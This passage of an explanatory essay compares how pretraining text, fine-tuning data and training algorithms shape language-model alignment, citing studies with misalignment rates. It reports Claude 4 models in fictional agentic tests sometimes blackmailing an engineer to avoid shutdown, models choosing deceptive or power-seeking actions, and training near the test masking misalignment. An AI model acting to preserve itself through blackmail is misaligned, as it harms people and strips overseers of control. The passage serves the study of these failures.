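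| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions used for the documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same SFT on more than two million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with unchanged pretraining chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, while the model given extra documents about aligned AI did so 9 percent of the time. The algorithm and post-training data were identical, so they can't explain the 25-point gap.

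The experiment's design limits how far its results generalise. The safety examples in the later training mostly covered misuse and toxic content, whereas the test covered deception and power-seeking. Later training aimed at those problems might have closed the gap. Each pretraining condition also had only one run.

After SFT and DPO, the model pretrained with extra documents on misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model with unchanged pretraining. This result doesn't fit the simple idea that models imitate the AI systems they have read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a bad behaviour early on can make it easier to train away. If so, the effect of a pretraining document depends on the training that follows.

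Both studies also make pretraining hard to separate from later training. The refusal dialogues that Maini and colleagues put into pretraining are much like the examples developers normally use for SFT. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in a final billion tokens of pretraining. The misalignment rate after SFT and DPO was then 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents were present throughout. In both studies, finished assistants wrote much of the new text, so some of the good behaviour may come from those assistants' preference training.

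### Training on reasons

Datasets that share the label "safety data" can also differ from one another. In an earlier case study, *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where they controlled software tools and could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its Claude 4 models sometimes did so. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tried several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why*.

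They concluded that the later training had mainly failed to discourage such behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools. In an unfamiliar setting, they argue, the model reverted to what its pretraining text had led it to predict an AI would do in a dramatic story. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name, which fits this explanation. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

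The most useful comparison here kept the training method and the demonstrated action the same. The researchers ran SFT on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant faced a dilemma much like those in the test and declined to do wrong. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

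In a third dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems, and the assistant, which faced no dilemmas itself, gave careful answers based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Three million tokens of this data produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. Leaving out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution raised the misbehaviour rate to 19 percent.

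These results support the pretraining account where later training leaves gaps, and the data account where good examples fill them. "The data matter most" is still an incomplete answer, because two datasets with the same correct actions had very different effects, and a dataset on a different kind of problem worked as well as a much larger one that resembled the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested the two kinds of intervention together. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about aligned AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and that other developers might get different results.

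### Where the algorithm could still matter

Preference pairs constrain a model most on prompts that resemble them. Many models can fit the same pairs, and the algorithm and its settings help determine which one training produces. Differences between algorithms should therefore be larger where preference data are sparse or test prompts differ from the training prompts.

The safety comparisons partly fit this account. The algorithms Janiak and colleagues compared differed most on unfamiliar requests, and those Qin and colleagues compared differed widely on Llama 3 in a language missing from the safety data.

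But unfamiliarity doesn't reliably produce a gap, no algorithm consistently performs best, and differences in settings may explain part of the largest gaps. The choice of algorithm also can't explain the differences that Tice et al. and Maini et al. produced by changing only what came before a fixed training recipe.

### What each account would mean for optimism

If the assistant's character comes from pretraining, developers start with a great advantage. A model trained on human writing can already behave like a patient, honest helper, and it may take little training to make that behaviour the default. But the same writing contains liars and murderous fictional computers, and equally little training might bring out their behaviour. Training on ordinary mathematics problems undid much of the safety training in Maini and colleagues' standard model, which is a reason for concern. Their safety-pretrained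 models and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that developers can also improve the starting point, though Tice and colleagues' method lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on average across seven capability benchmarks.

If alignment comes from the SFT and preference data, it depends on material that people can inspect and correct. The main worry is that developers can't write an example for every situation, and Anthropic found with Claude 4 that it had neglected a whole category of situations. The advice dataset gives some reason for optimism, because its lessons carried over to situations it didn't contain.

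If the algorithm determines how a model behaves on inputs its training data doesn't cover, better algorithms could make assistants safer where examples are hardest to collect. Similar scores on familiar tests would also offer little reassurance, because a developer could choose between two models that scored equally well and learn only after release that one complies with many more unfamiliar harmful requests.

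The small average spread between algorithms doesn't favour any of these outlooks. It is compatible with a good pretrained character, with good data, and with a serious flaw that all the algorithms share.

### From chat benchmarks to high-stakes agents

None of the experiments that crossed algorithms with datasets or starting models tested an agent with tools and an opportunity to cause serious harm. They mostly measured whether a judge liked a response, whether an answer was correct, or whether a model refused a harmful request. In the blackmail scenario, nobody asks the model for anything harmful. It has a goal, learns that someone is about to shut it down, and finds private information it could use. A model could refuse every harmful request in a chat benchmark and still misuse that information.

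Kutasov and colleagues report that chat-based safety training was sufficient when people used the models mainly for chat, but not once the models worked as agents. The models improved faster on agent tests when the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmful-request conversations, even though the tools were of no use for those requests. Whether safety training carries over can therefore depend on features of the setting that have nothing to do with ethics.

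Better scores on an agent test aren't always good evidence of alignment either. Training on dilemmas closely resembling the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose developers had used the broader methods. Training on similar problems had made the test less useful for detecting misalignment.

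Tice and colleagues asked questions that come closer to the relevant dangers than a refusal benchmark does, but choosing between two written actions is much easier than acting well through a long task. Their models were too weak for realistic agent tests. Claude Opus 4.5 was capable enough, and it had a misbehaviour rate of zero on Anthropic's blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that they can't rule out harmful autonomous action in situations their tests don't cover.
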